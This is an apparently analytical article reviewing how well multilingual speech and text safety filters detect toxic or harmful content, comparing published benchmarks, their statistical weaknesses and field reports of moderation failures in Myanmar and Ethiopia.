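A researcher could test the hypothesis without an attack by passing clean FLEURS recordings in many languages through a codec at several compression levels. Transcribing the recordings before and after compression would show how many errors it adds in each language, and word pairs such as *pal* and *phal* would show which contrasts disappear. If a compression level raised errors in Hindi but not in English, a developer would need to choose the level separately for each language.

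## Content filters for speech: tests and field reports

Most published tests of content filters use text, and tests in low-resource languages mostly use machine translations of English requests. On recorded speech in 30 languages, filters that classify transcripts and filters that classify audio work about equally well on average, but the samples in languages such as Swahili are too small to show which works better there. Investigators have documented serious moderation failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia, though neither case shows that a speech filter failed.

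### How errors add up

*UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025) is a cascaded filter that transcribes speech, then uses text classifiers to detect toxic language in seven Indian languages. A cascaded filter may also translate the transcript into English before a guard model labels it.

Suppose a guard model can recognise a threat only if the words "kill", "her" and "tonight" all reach it. If the recogniser gets each word wrong with probability w, regardless of its other mistakes, the chance that all three survive is:

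P = (1 − w)³

The table uses the word error rate (WER) for w. This is slightly pessimistic, because WER also counts extra words, which don't remove anything.

| WER | One word survives | Three words survive | Five words survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 14% (SraVaani in Hindi) | 86% | 64% | 47% |
| 34% (top-ranked model in PazaBench) | 66% | 29% | 13% |

Stages after transcription also miss some threats. If translation preserves 90% of threats and the guard model detects 90% of those, the whole chain catches 69% of threats at a word error rate of 5% and 23% at a word error rate of 34%.

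Real filters usually do better than this, because few threats depend on exactly three words. A guard model can often work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence, and may recognise a misspelt word. Errors also cluster in some recordings. If a recogniser got every word wrong in 34% of recordings and none wrong in the others, its WER would still be 34%, but it would get all three words right in 66% of recordings instead of 29%.

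The words that matter most to a filter may also be the hardest to recognise. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) cites earlier findings that recognisers make many errors on informal speech, profanity and mixed languages. A recogniser can also invent text, replacing a threat with a harmless sentence, like the Turkish greeting, or putting a threat into the transcript of someone who never made one.

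Few studies measure how much accuracy filters lose to recognition errors. *MUTEX* (2026), a paper on finding toxic phrases in Urdu text, mentions preliminary experiments in which recognition errors lowered the F1 score, but does not make clear whether the score fell by 8.4% or to 8.4%. *AudioGuard* (2026) reports that adding errors to the transcripts used in training made its text classifier more robust. A developer could do the same for a low-resource language by training the guard model on the recogniser's real output.

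### Languages claimed and languages tested

Guard models for text now claim to cover many languages. The table compares these claims with some of the published tests.

| Guard model | Languages claimed | Languages in the test | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | 100 | 11 low-resource languages, plus others with more data | Mostly machine translation |
| IndicGuard | 11 | Those 11 and six others | Machine translation from English or Hindi |
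| TWGuard | Mandarin as used in Taiwan | The same | Taiwanese chats and forum posts, some rewritten by a language model |
| PolyGuard | 17 | 11, none low-resource | Sentences that native speakers wrote or checked |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | The same 11 | The same sentences |

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, started with an encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 and averaged the encoder's output for each language. They sorted languages with similar averages into eight groups and chose 13 well-resourced languages for training, one or two from each group. The idea is that training on Hindi should also help in Sindhi, because the encoder represents the two similarly.

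In that example, a version trained only on Hindi had an F1 of 86.1% in Sindhi, compared with 85.6% for a version trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, the version trained on Hindi was less than a point behind the one trained on Assamese. But the Sindhi and Assamese data were machine translations, so real data in those languages might have helped more.

The larger CREST model had an average F1 of 86.3% in English and between 82.6% and 86.3% in the 11 low-resource languages. These averages hide bigger differences between tests:

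| Test | English | Hausa | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam2k | 82.8% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| HarmBench | 86.9% | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Aegis-CS2 | 85.2% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 78.1% | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Average of all six tests | 86.3% | 83.9% | 84.7% |

RedTeam2k and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a filter can't raise a false alarm on them and would score 100% by flagging everything. The other two tests in the table also contain harmless requests, and scores on them are about five to ten points lower in Hausa and Thai than in English. This drop is consistent with the filter flagging too many harmless requests in those languages, but F1 alone can't confirm it. Half the requests in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%, only slightly below CREST's score in Thai.

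In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on English and ten Indian languages. On users' requests, its F1 was 89% in English and 87–89% in the other ten. In six Indian languages left out of training, its F1 was lower, from 75% in Konkani to 84% in Nepali, but still much better than guessing.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard raised no false alarms on XSTest, a collection of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, but their percentages suggest a mistake in the test. Accuracy was 58.57% on unsafe requests, 100% on safe ones and 58.67% overall. The overall figure is so close to the figure for unsafe requests that almost every request must have been counted as unsafe. All the published percentages fit a test with 449 unsafe requests and one safe request, so the claim of no false alarms may rest on a single request.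 The filter also let through about 41% of the requests counted as unsafe.

#### What machine translation leaves out

A machine-translated test shows whether a filter recognises English ideas in another language. Such a test contains little local slang, few local insults and none of the spelling that people use online. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this, and note that CREST did worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culturally specific material. The larger model's F1 there was 57%.

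In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular Taiwanese forum. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts (44%). About 69% of these misses were phrased as mock-innocent questions, a style common on Taiwanese forums. Others used Hokkien words spelt with Chinese characters. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, caught more unsafe prompts but raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them on political subjects that people in Taiwan discuss freely.

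Mandarin has more training data than nearly any other language, so a lack of Mandarin text can't be the main reason for these errors. Further training on Taiwanese examples raised Llama Guard's F1 from 68% to 97%. A version trained on only 1,078 examples reached 96%, which is encouraging for communities with little data. However, the training and test prompts came from the same sources, and most of the human-labelled unsafe prompts came from the forum, so the filter may partly have learned to recognise the forum's style.

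#### PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard in 11 languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested both models on implicit hate, which contains no slurs, swearing or open insults, and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences. The table shows four of the 11 languages.

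| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 26% | 1% | 61% |
| Spanish | 9% | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| Arabic | 63% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

Both models officially cover Arabic and Hindi. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

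A larger model helped mainly in languages where the smaller one already worked. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a model gives a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one; guessing would give 50%. Across nine languages, the smallest Qwen3Guard averaged 65% and the 8B version averaged 81%. In Arabic the figure rose from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers could judge the same sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

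The Hindi result matters for speech because a recogniser may write a language in the wrong script. If it writes Hindi in Latin letters, a guard model could miss most of the implicit hate even when every word is transcribed correctly. The test doesn't prove that the script caused the misses, since it included no Hindi in Devanagari for comparison.

It is also a harsh test, because the developers built these models to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops the kind of filter they favour in the paper, but they tested none of its products and released their data and code. None of the 11 languages is low-resource, so the results provide little evidence about how well Qwen3Guard works in the other hundred or so languages its developers claim it covers.

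### Toxic speech in 30 languages

*MuTox* has the broadest comparison between classifying audio and classifying transcripts. Its classifier takes a list of numbers representing a sentence's meaning. Compatible encoders can produce that list from speech or text, so the researchers could run the same classifier on the audio and on a Whisper large-v2 transcript.

They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

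| Language | Toxic clips in the test | AUC from sound | AUC from transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 486 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Russian | 161 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 174 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Urdu | 278 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tagalog | 88 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Swahili | 89 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bengali | 38 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average of 30 languages | | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Transcripts gave the higher AUC in 19 languages and sound in nine, with two ties. The *MuTox* team suggests that transcription quality may explain the differences but did not test this. If it does, transcripts should score higher where Whisper is accurate, and sound should score higher where it is not. English, Swahili and Tagalog fit that pattern, but in Dutch, which has plenty of training data, sound scored 11 points higher.

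The Swahili result is also inconclusive. With 89 toxic clips, the 95% margin of error on each AUC is about six points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Recall, the share of toxic clips caught, was even less stable across two sets of Swahili recordings when the threshold was fixed so that about one flag in ten was correct. The classifier caught 2% of toxic clips in one set and 61% in the other when working from sound, and 60% and 46% when working from transcripts. The sets contained 45 and 89 toxic clips.

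The AUCs shouldn't be used to rank languages, because the researchers chose clips differently across languages. English's lower AUC, for example, doesn't show that English is harder than Bengali. In English and Spanish, the researchers used a text classifier to find likely toxic clips and clearly harmless ones. In the other 28 languages, they relied largely on word lists and on toxicity scores for English translations, then added random clips.

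Likely toxic clips in all 30 languages were selected by their words, so the collection was less likely to include ordinary sentences that became threatening only through the speaker's tone. This favours transcript-based detection. Two other datasets cover tone more directly. *ToxicTone* (2025) labels Mandarin recordings by the source of the toxicity. *Beyond Content*, which does the same for more than 30,000 clips, found that using emotion, intonation and speaking rate significantly improved detection.

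#### Transfer from English and Spanish

*MuTox* also reports results for a classifier trained only on English and Spanish. Its average AUC on the other 28 languages was 0.77 from sound, compared with 0.80 after training on all 30 languages. From transcripts, it was 0.78 compared with 0.81. Leaving a language out of training therefore lowered AUC by about two or three points, as long as the encoder already covered that language.

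That condition limits which languages the classifier can cover. In March 2024, encoders were available for 57 languages in speech and 200 in text. The claimed coverage of more than 100 languages therefore depended on text for many of them, and a user would first have needed a recogniser to transcribe speech in those languages.

Word lists transferred much less well across languages. The team ran ETOX, a list-based filter for 200 languages, on Whisper's transcripts. It caught 89% of toxic clips in Finnish, with many false alarms, but missed every toxic clip in Mandarin and Urdu. An operator who knew only that ETOX included Urdu would have had no warning that it could fail there.

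#### Abuse in ten Indian languages

Sankaran and colleagues tested whether a classifier can detect abuse from sound when its encoder has not been trained on the language. They trained a small classifier on the output of CLAP, an encoder that had learned to match sounds with English descriptions. The recordings came from ADIMA, a collection of 11,775 clips in ten Indian languages.

The average macro-F1 was 76.6%. Before the encoder was adapted, scores ranged from 69% in Bhojpuri to 82% in Punjabi. The simpler method scored one to three points lower than a fully trained system in the five languages with published results for one. With only written descriptions of abusive and harmless speech and no labelled recordings, CLAP's macro-F1 was between 54% and 66%, so labelled abuse clips mattered far more than pretraining in the right language.

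Leaving the tested language out of the classifier's training made little difference on average. Scores fell in Haryanvi and Gujarati but rose in Tamil. Some signs of abuse, such as shouting, may be similar across these languages. The recordings all come from one collection, so they may also share other features.

The scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers trained two kinds of classifier and reported the better one for each language. They didn't run a recogniser on the same clips, so the experiment shows that detection from sound is possible but not whether it works better than detection from transcripts. The method would still suit a community with no usable recogniser, if it could collect and label a few thousand clips.

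### Safety of spoken assistants

A spoken assistant can fail to detect a harmful request, or detect it and answer anyway. Filters address the first problem. *AudioGuard* uses one classifier for the sound and another, TextGuard, for the transcript. TextGuard did better than its base model in all 17 languages tested. But those scores cover only the text classifier, so they don't show how the whole system would handle speech in those languages.

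*AHELM* (2025) used recordings from *MuTox* to test whether language models that accept audio can recognise toxic speech. GPT-4o mini Audio, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 87.4% accuracy. Alibaba's open Qwen2-Audio averaged 58.7%, and its accuracy in individual languages ranged from below 30% to above 85%.

The results for some languages probably rest on very few clips. One of Qwen2-Audio's scores, 28.6%, matches two right answers out of seven, and another, 38.5%, matches five out of 13. With so few clips, differences that large can easily be chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and each test has 100 items, the best and worst results will differ by about nine points on average. They recommend about 200 items per language to detect an error rate ten points higher in one language, and 800 to detect a difference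 of five points.

When most recordings are harmless, accuracy also overstates how well a filter detects toxic speech. Only 16% of the English clips in *MuTox* are toxic, so a model that flagged nothing would be right 84% of the time on a sample with the same mix.

Refusal measurements can also make a model look safe when it simply doesn't understand a harmful request and so doesn't give a harmful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows this with text. Across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful answers was 64% in English and 53% in four lower-resource languages. But when the researchers checked 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were real refusals. In just over half, the model had deflected because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

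Such a model may become more dangerous as its language skills improve, unless it also gets better at refusing. In the larger models tested, with 27 to 31 billion parameters, real refusals made up 55–81% of harmless answers in every language.

With speech, an assistant can also misunderstand a request because the recogniser garbled it. If this happens to a Hausa request for bomb-making instructions, the assistant may reply with something irrelevant, and a test that counts only harmful answers will record a success. A better test would use the same requests in typed and spoken form, with the spoken versions recorded by several native speakers. Speakers of the language would then label each answer as harmful, a refusal or a misunderstanding. If the assistant refused the typed requests but misunderstood the spoken ones, the developer would know that the recogniser was the problem.

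### Reports from the field

Laboratory tests can't show what happens on a platform with millions of users. Sabadin and colleagues summarise several reports on moderation outside English:

| Report | Finding | Speech involved? | Cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR, a consultancy commissioned by Facebook (2018) | Facebook had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar | Not mentioned | No failure traced to a language tool |
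| Amnesty International (2023) | Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and deal with content targeting Tigrayans in Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified such content | Not mentioned | Role of language tools not separated from other causes |
| Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) | Language models used to analyse content work much better in English than in many other languages | No, it concerned text models | Unequal training data identified as a problem, but no particular incident explained |

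The Myanmar and Ethiopia reports show that moderation can fail badly where a platform serves a language poorly, but not that better software would have prevented the harm. Even with a perfect speech recogniser, the same failure could occur if a company has too few moderators who speak the language, rules that don't fit the local conflict, or managers who respond too slowly.

Filters can also do harm by removing too much. Sabadin and colleagues cite AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, which notes documented cases in the Global South both of absent moderation and of censorship by keyword filters that ignored context. A speech filter that searches transcripts for keywords could make the same mistake, and recognition errors could add forbidden words that nobody said.

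None of these cases is a documented failure of a speech filter, but a few examples can't show how rare such failures are. Even a shortage of reports would be weak evidence of safety, because someone who understands the language has to hear a missed threat and report it before the failure can be documented. An investigator then has to find out that an automatic filter checked the recording and obtain the transcript or score to see what went wrong, which outsiders can rarely do.

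The filter's records can also be misleading. Suppose two language communities each send a million voice clips a month, and 5,000 of each community's clips contain threats. Assume also that the filter raises no false alarms.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of threats caught | 90% | 20% |
| Threats flagged | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Threats missed | 500 | 4,000 |
| Threats expected in 1,000 random unflagged clips | 0.5 | 4 |

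If the platform looked only at the flags, it would conclude that speakers of language B make far fewer threats, and it might assign fewer moderators to them. The last row shows how to find the mistake. A speaker of language B could listen to 1,000 unflagged five-second clips in about an hour and a half and would probably find several threats, whereas a reviewer in language A would probably find one or none.
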